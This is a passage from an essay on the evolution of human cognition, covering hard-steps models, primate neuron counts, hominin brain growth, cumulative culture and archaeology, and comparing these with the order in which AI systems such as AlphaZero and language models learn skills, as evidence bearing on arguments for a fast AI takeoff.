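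The popular candidates for hard steps are spaced fairly evenly, as the model predicts on average. Mills and colleagues calculate a mean gap of 0.84 billion years, with the longest gap only two or three times the shortest. But randomly dividing a window of time usually produces much less even gaps. With five hard steps in 5 billion years, the shortest of the four gaps between them would average about 0.2 billion years and the longest about 1.7 billion. The real gaps are suspiciously regular, possibly because of how Carter chose the steps. Two of the Earth's four geological eons are about twice as long as the others, so he gave each of the long ones two hard steps instead of one, which uses the model's prediction of even spacing to choose the evidence for it.

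The astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver makes a broader objection in *A Lonely Universe* (Inference, 2022). Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took their transitions from our own ancestry and assumed that intelligent life elsewhere would need similar ones. To Lineweaver, this is like using the date of the Great Vowel Shift, a change in English pronunciation, to predict when the same shift will happen on other planets. Another route to intelligence might have easier steps. The objection matters less for estimating how hard our own route was than for inferring how hard it is for intelligence to evolve in general.

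### Rare luck or slow oxygen

Carter assumed that the steps were hard and estimated their number, whereas Snyder-Beattie and colleagues fixed the number and estimated the expected time for each step. They began by giving equal weight to every order of magnitude between the time a bacterium takes to divide and ten billion billion years. They then updated on the dates of the transitions, correcting for the fact that observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved. With four transitions, their starting assumptions gave an 18 per cent probability that intelligence had better than a 1 per cent chance of evolving on a planet like Earth. Updating on the dates reduced that 18 per cent to 0.03 per cent.

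But the dates can only rule out short expected waits. An expected wait of a trillion years fits them about as well as one of a billion billion, so the probability given to very long waits depends mostly on the starting assumptions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues admit that their upper limit on the expected wait is arbitrary. With three transitions, they would have to lower it to 40 billion years to get even a 10 per cent probability that intelligence had a better than one in ten chance of evolving. They consider a limit that low unreasonable because nobody knows how most of these transitions happened.

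Their estimate would change a great deal if there were evidence of a second independent origin of life, or evidence that life began within 5 million years of the Earth becoming habitable. It would not change that much if there were evidence of complex cells 3 billion years ago, even though this would more than halve the time they took to appear.

Mills and colleagues reject the assumption that the steps could have happened at any time. Carter found it hard in 1983 to think of a reason for a long delay, but Mills and colleagues propose several, based on research into the Earth's history. Judging by the altitude of the highest permanent settlements, humans need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen. The atmosphere has reliably had that much only since about 400 million years ago, when 91 per cent of the Earth's history had already passed. Complex cells need far less, but even that amount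 was probably missing until about 2.2 billion years ago. Oxygen cannot explain when life or photosynthesis began, because both began before there was a significant amount of it. Mills and colleagues suggest that the oceans may have had to cool below about 70 degrees before photosynthesis could begin.

They also question whether the candidate steps really happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking them improbable. Plants and most algae get the ability to photosynthesise from a bacterium that one of their ancestors absorbed more than a billion years ago. Biologists widely believed that this had happened only once, until they recognised that the ancestors of *Paulinella*, an amoeba, had absorbed a different bacterium about 100 million years ago. Only three species of this kind are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that it had happened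 twice. Other steps may have happened only once because the first lineage to succeed took all the available space, or changed the environment so that no other lineage could follow.

Carter had already answered the oxygen objection in 2007. He argued that life itself caused oxygen to rise, because sexual reproduction sped up evolution and produced many new kinds of organisms, whose buried remains kept carbon from recombining with oxygen. On this view, the rise in oxygen was a by-product of a hard step, so it does not remove the need for one. He added that even if the delay had an outside cause, the remaining window would still leave room for one or two hard steps.

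Mills and colleagues reply that once photosynthesis existed, a rise in oxygen may have been only a matter of time. They accept that if the rise was a lucky event, the hard-steps model would still hold, with geological steps in place of biological ones. They describe their view as a testable alternative, not a refutation. If they are right, astronomers should find oxygen in the atmospheres of many older Earth-like planets.

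Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tested a version of the oxygen explanation. They assumed that land vertebrates could not evolve until 800 million years ago, and intelligence could not evolve until 340 million years ago. This made faster steps more probable, but there was still a more than 60 per cent probability that intelligence has less than one chance in 10^12 of evolving. They argued that any rival theory has to explain every long wait, and that chance explains them all with the fewest assumptions.

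Mills and colleagues explain the early waits better, because scientists can check how much oxygen an organism needs without knowing when it evolved. But their theory explains less about the last 400 million years, because there was enough oxygen for humans long before humans evolved. Carter's theory and theirs both weaken the argument of Brooks, who took the billions of years before animals as a measure of how hard it is to move and sense. If Carter is right, the length of that wait can't show which steps were harder, and if Mills and colleagues are right, it mostly reflects changes in the Earth.

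The dispute is still open. According to *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), the criticism has reduced the impact of Hanson's "grabby aliens", a model of spreading civilisations that relies on hard steps. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) nevertheless uses Carter's reasoning to argue that life's early start on Earth does not show that life starts easily.

### Abilities that evolved more than once

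Observers will always find that their own ancestors took every step needed to produce observers, but other lineages need not have taken the same steps. Shulman and Bostrom therefore treat repeated evolution as evidence that the selection effect does not undermine. Abilities that human ancestors never needed, such as echolocation, also provide such evidence. Someone who thinks it equally likely that echolocation appears on 1 per cent or 100 per cent of planets like ours should favour 100 per cent by a hundred to one after learning that bats echolocate.

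Intelligent behaviour has evolved in several distantly related groups of animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm with a very simple nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles. They have good memories, communicate visually and use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves, pass on ways of using them, and deceive other birds to protect their food stores. Crows and parrots think with brains organised very differently from a mammal's. Elephants use tools, have some sense of number and recognise themselves in mirrors.

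This is good evidence that evolution could get from simple nerves to learning, memory and simple tool use without extraordinary luck. It also counts against the claim that basic cognition is the hard part, because much of basic cognition evolved repeatedly, while complex cognition is known only in humans and perhaps their closest relatives. But complex cognition is so recent that it has hardly had time to evolve twice, and the first species to develop it may prevent others from doing the same. Mills and colleagues suggest that it may have evolved several times among hominins before our ancestors drove the others to extinction. They also cite a review that found no higher mental ability in humans that lacks some precursor in other animals.

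Shulman and Bostrom caution that an octopus or a crow may think in a way that cannot be extended to human level, just as a chess program can't be extended to running a company. The separate lineages also inherited useful parts from their common ancestor. Eyes evolved many times, for example, but all of them use the same family of light-sensitive proteins. Nerves may be another lucky inheritance, unless comb jellies evolved theirs separately. Lineweaver points out that eyes, wings and complex bodies evolved repeatedly only among organisms with complex cells, so their repeated evolution is no evidence that complex cells were easy to evolve.

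Some luck may also have affected several lineages at once. If large-brained birds and mammals could spread only after an asteroid killed most of the dinosaurs, then crows, elephants and humans all owe their intelligence partly to the same accident. Octopuses are probably better evidence in this respect, because they evolved in the sea and share little history with us.

### Timelines that speed up

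The inventor Ray Kurzweil drew the best-known timeline in which evolution accelerates up to the present. He plotted the age of each milestone, from the origin of life to the personal computer, against the time until the next. With both axes logarithmic, the points lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil takes this as a sign that progress will keep speeding up.

Critics reply that the acceleration comes from people listing more events near the present, because they know and care more about them. This kind of selection can produce the same line even if nothing accelerated. Suppose someone picks events from 4 billion, 2 billion and 1 billion years ago, and keeps halving the age until the thirty-third event, about a year ago. Each gap is half as long as the one before, whatever the events are.

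Kurzweil answered by combining fifteen lists compiled by other people, and found the same trend. This shows that he did not create the pattern by choosing convenient events, but the compilers all lived in the present and could share the same bias. Carter's six steps show no clear acceleration over nearly the same span of life's history, because he was looking for rare biological accidents and had no reason to include inventions such as the printing press.

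A measured quantity, such as the amount of computation a dollar buys, can show real acceleration without anyone choosing milestones. There is no comparable measure of cognition over evolutionary time. The closest measure from fossils is brain size, which leaves out how the brain worked.

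## How big was the step from ape to human?

The argument for a fast takeoff includes three separate claims about the step from ape to human: that it was short, sudden and small. A step is short if it took little time, sudden if most of the change came in a small part of that time, and small if it needed few changes to the brain and the genes that build it. A small change can still have enormous effects, and the argument depends on this.

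### A bigger primate brain

In 2005 the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a quick way to count neurons. They dissolve brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stain the nuclei that come from neurons, and count a sample under a microscope. This method gives about 86 billion neurons for a human brain. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives estimates of 28 billion for a chimpanzee and 33 billion for a gorilla. Humans therefore have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, rather than the four times Scott Alexander gave. The earlier increase, from macaques to chimpanzees, was proportionally larger, since macaques have only 6.4 billion according to *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*.

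Rodent species with more neurons also tend to have larger neurons, so their brains quickly become bulky. Primate brains can add neurons without growing as quickly. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* summarises Herculano-Houzel's main finding, that in terms of neuron numbers the human brain is a "linearly scaled-up primate brain". In *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014), she and her colleagues report that the human brain has the mass expected for a primate with that many neurons. The cortex, the folded outer layer involved in reasoning and language, also has the expected share of the brain's neurons, though their total number stands out.

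Having many neurons doesn't help cognition much if few of them are in the cortex. An elephant has about 250 billion neurons, but only 5.6 billion are in its cortex, compared with about 16 billion in a human's. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* therefore proposes that the large number of neurons in the human cortex is the most likely explanation for human cognitive abilities.

*The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies with average counts of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons in the human cortex. Within each study, some people had at least twice as many neurons as others. Some of this variation may be measurement error. If much of it is real, people learn to talk and calculate with very different numbers of neurons, so the threefold difference in neurons between humans and chimpanzees is a less convincing explanation for their difference in cognition.

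Researchers also disagree about the popular view that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, grew more than the rest of the brain. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* reports that only 7.6 per cent of human cortical neurons are there, close to the 8 per cent in comparable areas of a mouse. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats older figures by the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, who gave the prefrontal cortex nearly 30 per cent of the human neocortex and 17 per cent of the chimpanzee's. Brodmann compared amounts of tissue, while the first paper counted neurons and drew the boundary of the region further forward. If Brodmann was right, evolution changed the proportions of the brain as well as its size. Neither method can detect changes in how neurons connect.

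Tripling the number of neurons may have taken only a small evolutionary change. Neurons come from progenitor cells in the embryo, which first multiply by splitting in two. Each round doubles the number of progenitors, so fewer than two extra rounds would be enough to triple the number of neurons. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that small changes in gene regulation, which prolonged growth before birth, may account for much of the human brain's size.

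### How fast brains grew

*Sahelanthropus*, one of the earliest possible hominins, had a brain of about 350 cubic centimetres, slightly smaller than a chimpanzee's. *Australopithecus africanus*, which lived between roughly 3 and 2 million years ago, had a brain of about 460 cubic centimetres, and modern humans average about 1,350. Nearly 90 per cent of the growth therefore came in the last 3 million years or so, a much shorter period than the 7 million years usually given for the step. But 3 million years is about 120,000 generations, so the brain grew by an average of less than a hundredth of a cubic centimetre per generation.

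Even with an average this small, brains might have stayed the same size for long periods and then grown abruptly whenever a new species appeared. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, using 285 skulls from 21 species. They separated the change within each species from the differences between species, allowing for body size. Because the dates, family tree and classification of many fossils are uncertain, they ran the analysis 1,000 times with different plausible versions of each.

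They found that brains grew within species over time. After accounting for that growth and for body size, they found that later species did not have larger brains than earlier ones, and that the number of times a lineage had split made no difference. Brains also grew faster in more recent species, and fastest in Neanderthals. So the growth was gradual but accelerating, as one would expect if larger brains and richer culture reinforced each other.

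The main weakness is the data on body size. For 184 of the 285 skulls, there is no estimate of the individual's weight, so Püschel and colleagues drew one at random from the range for its species. Random weights hide any link between brain size and body size within a species. If later members of a species also had bigger bodies, some of the apparent growth in relative brain size may just reflect growth in bodies. Püschel and colleagues reply that this link is weak in living primates and that filling the gaps another way gave the same results. Only eight of the species have more than ten skulls, so there is little direct evidence about trends in the others.

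An earlier study reached a similar conclusion. *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent* attributes 64 or 88 per cent of the increase in brain size to growth within lineages, depending on how finely one divides the fossils into species. The rest came from the arrival of larger-brained species of *Homo* and the extinction of smaller-brained hominins.

### Estimating the intelligence of extinct primates

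Brain size is only an indirect measure of ability. Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2023), in *The ten-million-year explosion*, tried to estimate ability itself. For each of 68 living primate species, they started with counts of how often researchers had reported five kinds of behaviour: using tools, extracting hidden food, innovating, learning from others and deceiving others. After correcting for how much researchers had studied each species, they averaged the counts into a single score for general ability. They worked out how this score rises with brain volume and used that relationship to estimate scores for humans and 68 extinct species.

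The table gives some of their results. A score of 0 is the primate average, and each unit is one standard deviation.

| Species | Brain volume (cm³) | Score | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tufted capuchin | 67 | 0.37 | Behaviour |
| Bonobo | 341 | 0.14 | Behaviour |
| Chimpanzee | 368 | 1.24 | Behaviour |
| Gorilla | 490 | 0.02 | Behaviour |
| *Sahelanthropus* | 350 | 0.87 | Brain volume |
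| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 446 | 1.27 | Brain volume |
| *Homo habilis* | 624 | 2.02 | Brain volume |
| *Homo erectus* | 991 | 3.57 | Brain volume |
| Modern human | 1,349 | 5.08 | Brain volume |
| Neanderthal | 1,404 | 5.31 | Brain volume |

Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues conclude that general ability evolved in bursts, and that the largest burst followed the split from gorillas about 10 million years ago. This is weaker evidence for a sudden step than it looks, because every hominin score in the table was calculated from brain volume alone, which is why Neanderthals score higher than we do. The conversion is unreliable even among the living species it was based on. Gorillas have the largest brains in that group but score about average, well below capuchins, whose brains are a seventh of the size. The method also applies the conversion to hominin brains nearly three times larger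 than any in that group.

The study supports its scores by comparing them with an earlier measure of how flexibly primates learn, but that measure was also derived from brain volume, so close agreement is expected. The finding of bursts does not contradict Püschel and colleagues, because the method uses only one value for each species. It cannot detect growth within a species, so gradual growth of that kind will look like a jump from one species to the next.

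### What the genes show

The protein-coding sequences of humans and chimpanzees are 99 per cent identical, but the rest of their genomes has tens of millions of differences, some of which control when and where genes are active. Most of the differences probably do nothing. *Genomic approaches for understanding the evolution of the human brain* (Song, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews the few that seem to matter.

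Some of the genetic differences between humans and other apes are extra copies of genes. Roughly ten of the about 100 genes that duplicated in humans are active and intact in everyone whose genome researchers have examined. *ARHGAP11B* and *NOTCH2NL* affect the production of neurons and may have helped enlarge the brain. Two copies of *SRGAP2* affect the branches on which neurons receive signals, and may have made human neurons mature more slowly.

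Other genetic changes are in the switches that control genes. The best-studied switch is *HARE5*, which lies near a gene involved in brain growth. Researchers put the human version into mice, and swapped the human and chimpanzee versions in lab-grown cells. The human version made progenitor cells able to produce more neurons. Song and colleagues call this one of only a few cases in which anyone has firmly linked a human-specific change outside the protein-coding genes to a trait, more than 20 years after the first human genome was sequenced.

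Several of these discoveries concern the number of neurons, which fits the idea that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. But researchers may have found these changes because cell growth is easy to test. In one screen, researchers deleted 409 stretches of DNA that had changed unusually fast in humans, and 15 of the deletions affected how neural stem cells multiply. Such an experiment would not detect a change that improved memory or the ability to learn grammar. Song and colleagues say it is still unclear whether traits like these came from a few changes with large effects or many with small ones, so the genetic evidence does not yet show that the step was small.

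### Apes and toddlers

Comparing apes with small children helps show what individual human minds can do before they have absorbed much culture. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On physical problems, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or comparing quantities, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right. On social problems, such as understanding a pointing gesture, the children got about 74 per cent right and the apes about half that. The gap was widest in social learning. After watching someone get a reward out of a tube, most of the children copied the method, but most of the apes did not.

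At that age, a child's brain is already more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's. If a larger brain mainly made individuals better at solving problems, the children should have done better than the chimpanzees on the physical tests. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, and that these skills make other distinctively human cognitive abilities possible.

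The comparison was not entirely fair, because the demonstrators were human, which made the social tests easier for children than for apes. It also included children of only one age. In 2014 Victoria Wobber, Herrmann and others tested children and apes between two and four years old. The two-year-olds did as well as the apes on physical problems, but by four the children were well ahead, while the apes had hardly improved. The children's social advantage comes first, and a more general one follows. The general advantage could develop because children learn so much from other people in those two years, or because their brains are still growing, and the tests can't separate these explanations.

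Apes can also learn more from each other than these results suggest. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary a machine that released peanuts if they fetched a ball, held a drawer open and put the ball inside. None of them worked out how to use it in three months. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each group, 14 others learned to use it. Chimpanzees can therefore acquire a skill they didn't invent for themselves, an ability many researchers had considered uniquely human.

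Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) think humans have the same kinds of mental machinery as other primates but can process much more information. They attribute language, logic and complex tool use to this greater capacity rather than to special human skills. Their theory fits the neuron counts well, and it supports a fast takeoff more than Herrmann and colleagues' theory does, because developers can buy more capacity. If Herrmann and colleagues are right, humans instead became better at learning from each other, and an AI that has already learned from human text may have little left to gain from a similar change.

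### When copying is good enough

Cumulative culture is knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations, beyond what any individual could invent. It can grow only if people add to it faster than they lose it. Suppose a skill survives each passage from one person to the next with probability *p*. The chance that it first fails at the *n*th passage is *p*^(*n*−1)(1 − *p*), and the average number of passages up to and including that failure is 1/(1 − *p*). Halving the failure rate therefore doubles this average.

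Poor copying affects complicated skills most. If a skill has 20 steps and learners copy each step correctly 95 per cent of the time, only 36 per cent will get the whole skill right. If they copy each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, 82 per cent will.

So far there is no threshold, since the chain just gets longer as copying improves. A threshold appears when existing skills lead to new ones, as when the glue from one tool makes another possible. Suppose that in each generation, people invent seven new skills for every 100 they already have. If they also lose 10 per cent of their skills per generation, the total shrinks by 3 per cent each time until almost nothing is left. If slightly better copying cuts the loss to 5 per cent, the total grows by 2 per cent per generation and doubles every 35 generations, or about 900 years.

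The numbers are invented, but they show how a gradual change in the brain could have had a sudden effect. But just above the threshold, where the total grows by only 0.1 per cent per generation, it takes about 17,000 years to double, so a species could pass the threshold and still look much the same for tens of thousands of years.

A community can also cross the threshold without better brains, by having more learners or by relearning lost skills from its neighbours. If three people independently try to learn a skill and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is only one in a thousand.

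*Farewell to Behavioural Modernity?* (Sterelny and Hiscock, 2025) uses points like this to argue that no mental threshold separates species that can accumulate culture from species that can't. This argument is a reply to the psychologists Michael Tomasello and Claudio Tennie, who think that cumulative culture requires accurate copying, which in turn requires a special ability to imitate that evolved late.

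Sterelny and Hiscock answer that foragers learn few of their important skills by imitating movements. Tracking an animal is not a sequence of movements. A toolmaker can't repeat a fixed routine either, because every stone has a different shape and breaks differently, so a learner has to understand what each stage is for. Children in forager societies learn mainly by doing. They spend their days in mixed-age playgroups, with miniature tools and plenty of chances to watch adults. This works only if adults find enough food to support years of play, and if predators have learned to stay away from the camp. In the formula, *p* therefore depends on how people live as well as on what their brains can do.

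This weakens the case for a special imitation ability, but there is still a threshold at which growth turns into decline, whatever combination of mental abilities, population size and customs determines the rate of loss. Sterelny and Hiscock also accept that people became better at combining information from different sources, and that changes in the brain probably contributed.

### Culture or brainpower

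Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) makes the best-known case that humans owe their success to accumulated knowledge, not individual intelligence. His favourite evidence is European explorers who were stranded in places where local people lived comfortably. The explorers had large brains, strong motives and often months to work out how to find food, but many of them starved or survived only because local people helped them. Henrich has also argued that Tasmanians lost complex tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia, because difficult skills are harder to maintain in a small population. Other researchers dispute that explanation, but the stranded explorers are enough to show that a human brain is of little use without the right knowledge.

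Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, uses this against the common analogy that AI will be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. He argues that the gap between humans and chimpanzees consists mainly of two "zero-to-one" differences: humans have symbolic language, and they improve on the technology of earlier generations. In his view, nobody can take those steps a second time. A better theory of biology, for example, could not match the change from having no theory to having one. Vinding adds that both differences developed long after the split from chimpanzees, over thousands of years of cultural change in which many people exchanged ideas and built on each other's inventions. He infers that an improvement in a single machine is unlikely to have a comparable effect on its own.

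The usual reply is that the capacity for culture is itself cognitive. In the 20th century several psychologists raised chimpanzees in human homes, surrounded by human language and tools, and none learned to hold a conversation. A human baby from any society learns whatever language and technology it grows up with. Culture explains most of the difference between a modern physicist and a person of 100,000 years ago, who might have learned physics if taught, but it can't explain why a chimpanzee doesn't learn physics today. Vinding concedes much of this when he lists language learning, social learning and cooperation as differences between individual humans and chimpanzees.

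Vinding's claim that the step is unrepeatable is also open to doubt. Language can be invented for the first time only once, but a chimpanzee could not have listed language among the things it lacked, and people may be no better at listing what they lack. Understanding something in principle also gives less protection than Vinding implies. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can follow each move a strong program makes and will still lose to it. His argument works better against the idea of one machine suddenly outgrowing the rest of the world. If humans succeeded because millions of people shared what they knew, a single improved brain is the wrong comparison. Many AI systems that share what they learn would be closer to the human case, and his argument does much less to rule out their outgrowing the rest of the world together.

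If culture made the difference, it is still unclear why only one lineage developed so much of it. Stout and Hecht (2017) point out that explaining this by some earlier ability, such as predicting what others will do, raises the same question, because that ability should have been useful to many animals. They discuss an alternative, that large brains have drawbacks for animals in general, and hominins happened to have traits that made the benefits greater than the drawbacks. One drawback, described by Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues, is that large-brained mammals mature late and have few young, so their populations recover slowly after a disaster. On this account, other apes could perhaps have evolved along the same lines, but the drawbacks would have outweighed the benefits for them.

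### A revolution that took 200,000 years

Archaeologists used to think that modern behaviour had appeared suddenly, because ornaments, cave art and finely made tools seemed to turn up together in Europe around 40,000 years ago, long after people with modern skeletons had evolved. According to *Culture, genes, and the human revolution*, Richard Klein argued that a single genetic mutation caused this change by giving people a "uniquely modern ability to adapt" to all sorts of conditions. If he were right, the last part of the human step would have been short, sudden and small.

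In 2000 Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks published the classic reply, "The revolution that wasn't". They argued that the revolution was an illusion created by looking mainly at Europe, where modern humans arrived late and brought their skills with them. In Africa the same skills had appeared at different times and places over more than 200,000 years. American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* likewise reports a growing conviction among some archaeologists that no sweeping change to modern behaviour happened in our species' recent past.

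The African record in Sterelny and Hiscock's account supports this. From about 300,000 years ago, toolmakers commonly shaped stones so that a single blow would split off a flake of predictable form. People were heating stone to make it easier to work by 160,000 years ago, and may have had javelins by 100,000 years ago. Some traditions lasted for thousands of years and then disappeared. One community in southern Africa made flasks out of ostrich eggs from about 90,000 to 80,000 years ago, but later remains at the site look like those elsewhere in the region.

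Small, poorly connected communities explain why skills came and went better than a mutation that gave people modern minds, because a few deaths can wipe out a skill that only a few people know. Sterelny and Hiscock add that the basic techniques all have rare forerunners from before 300,000 years ago. Earlier humans could apparently invent these techniques, but they didn't spread. They may have been too hard for most people to learn, or may have required too many resources, as new technologies often do at first.

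Sterelny and Hiscock admit that they have not ruled out biological change. They claim that social and environmental causes would be enough to explain the record, but they have not shown that those causes were responsible. The record is also very incomplete. Stibbard-Hawkes examined the belongings of recent hunter-gatherers and found that few of the things they made themselves have parts that would leave clear archaeological traces. People with fully modern minds can therefore leave almost nothing behind, and a skill may be much older than its first surviving example.

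Living people provide a better argument against Klein's late mutation. Human populations began to separate well over 100,000 years ago, yet children from every population can learn any language and any school subject. The simplest explanation is that their common ancestors already had the necessary brains. A later mutation could have spread between populations through interbreeding, but it would have had to reach every one of them.

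Sarah Constantin's 2022 essay "Is Human Intelligence Simple?", quoted in Roughly Daily's *Homo sapiens, the only creature endowed with reason*, argues that toolmaking and cooking appeared so far apart in time that a single change in the brain is unlikely to have produced both. Many other vertebrates can also solve problems, and she sees no sign that this general ability evolved surprisingly fast. But the abilities found only in *Homo sapiens* appeared surprisingly recently, so she thinks it reasonable to start by looking for one physical cause behind them.

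The African evidence makes a single cause less likely, because even the late skills did not appear at the same time. But a skill that spreads late need not depend on an ability that evolved late. Nobody thinks that writing, for example, needed a new kind of brain. If the abilities behind language and abstract thought were in place before human populations divided, people had them for at least 100,000 years before anyone used them for written mathematics, and that delay was cultural.

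## The order in which AI systems learn skills during training

Evolution happened once and left a patchy record, but developers can repeat a training run and give the same tests to copies of the system saved along the way, called checkpoints. If complex cognition generally emerges faster than basic cognition, the tests should show that a system needs most of its training for simple skills and then learns complex ones in a short stretch at the end. Hominins have existed for about 1.2 per cent of the time since the first nerves evolved, so a run that closely matched this timeline would use nearly 99 per cent of its compute on simple skills.

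AI training is only loosely comparable to evolution. The AI systems whose training is best documented play board games or process text, and their simplest skills, such as copying a word or valuing a chess piece, are very different from seeing and walking. Their training runs can show whether simple skills take longer to learn than the complex ones built on them, but not whether vision is harder than algebra.

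### Early gains are cheap

A language model's loss measures its error in pretraining, and is low when the model gave a high probability to the fragment of text that actually came next. As compute increases, loss falls along a curve close to a power law:

*L* = *L*∞ + *aC*^(−*b*)

Here *C* is compute, *L*∞ is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and *a* and *b* are positive numbers that researchers fit to the data. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a version with separate terms for model size and amount of data, and notes that such laws hold across many orders of magnitude.

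Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the removable part of the loss is 1.00 after one unit of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies this part by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, so it falls to 0.79 after 10 units, 0.63 after 100 and 0.50 after 1,000. Each of these steps removes about a fifth of what was left and needs ten times as much compute as the step before. The first 100 units, a tenth of the total, produce about three quarters of the improvement.

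Real figures show the same diminishing returns, though across separate models rather than stages of one training run. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the coding company Magic reports the loss of four of its models on mathematical reasoning they had not seen in training. At roughly 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, the losses were 0.890, 0.770, 0.647 and 0.587. The last improvement was half the size of the first and took a hundred times as much compute.

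Measured by loss, training reverses the evolutionary timeline, with progress fast at first and slow later. But loss is an average over all kinds of text. A model can reduce it a lot by learning spelling and common phrases, while learning to make correct deductions may improve its predictions of only a few words in a thousand. A small drop in loss late in training could therefore matter more than a large drop early on.

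Loss can also fall faster without a matching speedup in ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* describes an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The models' measured abilities have not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why. Tests of particular skills are therefore better evidence of ability than loss is.

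### Beginners and champions at Go

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It started from random play and saw no human games (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). The program used its games to adjust its network to predict the moves and the winner better, then played more games with the stronger network.

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), a summary of DeepMind's paper, describes how AlphaGo Zero played at several points in its training. After three hours it captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. After 19 hours it had learned the fundamentals of territory, influence and which groups of stones can survive. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol the year before. Advancing from beginner level to this strength took 33 hours, so the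 complex skills took eleven times as long to learn as the basic ones.

After that, progress was much slower. Go players measure strength with Elo ratings, on which a lead of 200 points means a 75 per cent chance of winning. AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, and The World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017) puts the best human at about 3,700. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 after 40 days, about 1,450 points above AlphaGo Lee, or 36 points per day of training. The smaller version had gone from random moves to AlphaGo Lee's level in a day and a half.

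The Go result fits one part of the fast-takeoff view, because the program passed through the whole range of human skill in less than two days and kept improving. But it did not struggle for long with the basics first.

### When AlphaZero learned chess

The successor, AlphaZero, used the same method for chess, shogi and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it reached superhuman play within 24 hours. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues examined what AlphaZero learned during training.

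Researchers recorded the activity inside AlphaZero's network at many checkpoints over one million training steps and tried to predict human chess concepts from it with a simple formula. For example, they tried to predict whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. If the predictions improved greatly during training, the network had probably learned to compute something close to that concept. They also measured how strongly each concept was related to AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning.

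| What AlphaZero learned | Training steps | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the pieces | 10,000–30,000 | 1–3% |
| Standard openings | 25,000–60,000 | 2.5–6% |
| King safety and threats | 32,000 onwards | 3% onwards |
| Refinement of opening play | 60,000–1,000,000 | 6–100% |

The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who co-wrote the paper with McGrath, compared games between different checkpoints before he saw these results. He thought that the version from step 16,000 valued pieces only crudely and lost games through bad exchanges, and that the version from step 32,000 valued them well. The main improvement between steps 32,000 and 64,000 was in judging king safety.

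AlphaZero's training record includes a small burst of complex learning. For the first 25,000 steps, AlphaZero rated the twenty possible opening moves about equally. Within the next 10,000 steps, it adopted the most popular human opening, moving the king's pawn two squares. McGrath and colleagues suggest that a good opening brought no noticeable advantage until the network had learned the value of the pieces. Supporters of the evolutionary claim have the same mechanism in mind, in which the basics make the next step easy. But the basics and the burst were both over after 6 per cent of the run, and AlphaZero kept refining its openings for the rest of it. McGrath and colleagues add that the timing of the burst depends on the training settings.

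AlphaZero also learned chess openings in a different order from people. Nearly all recorded games from before 1800 begin with the same king's pawn move, and players only gradually took up others. AlphaZero began by playing every opening move and then narrowed its choice. This suggests that the order in which one lineage of animals acquired its abilities is a weak guide to the order in which machines acquire theirs.

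### What language models learn first

Liu and colleagues tested language models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about 20 checkpoints each. They used 53 simple tasks, such as changing "run" to "running" or naming a country's capital, and 38 tasks that combined simple ones, such as changing "run" to "RUNNING". They counted a skill as learned once a model passed a fixed level of accuracy.

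The models learned to copy first. Next they learned to make simple changes to words, extract facts from a passage and work out what a pronoun refers to, followed by logic and simple knowledge of the world. They learned multi-step arithmetic and more complex reasoning last. The order was much the same in every model. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, Liu and colleagues found an average agreement of 0.81 between pairs of models. The agreement was much weaker when they measured each model against its own best performance, so the strong agreement depends on using the same pass mark for all models.

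In 54 of 76 cases, AI systems learned a combined task no earlier than either of the two tasks it was built from. In 19 cases they learned the combined task before one of those tasks, and in 3 they learned it before both.

This supports the idea that simple skills emerge before complex ones, roughly as they did in evolution, but not the idea that complex ones emerge faster. The hardest tasks trailed well behind the rest, and scores on most tasks that involved reversing a word stayed near zero throughout the trillion fragments of text that Liu and colleagues examined. Their scoring also made complex tasks look late, because they counted an answer as correct only if every part was right.

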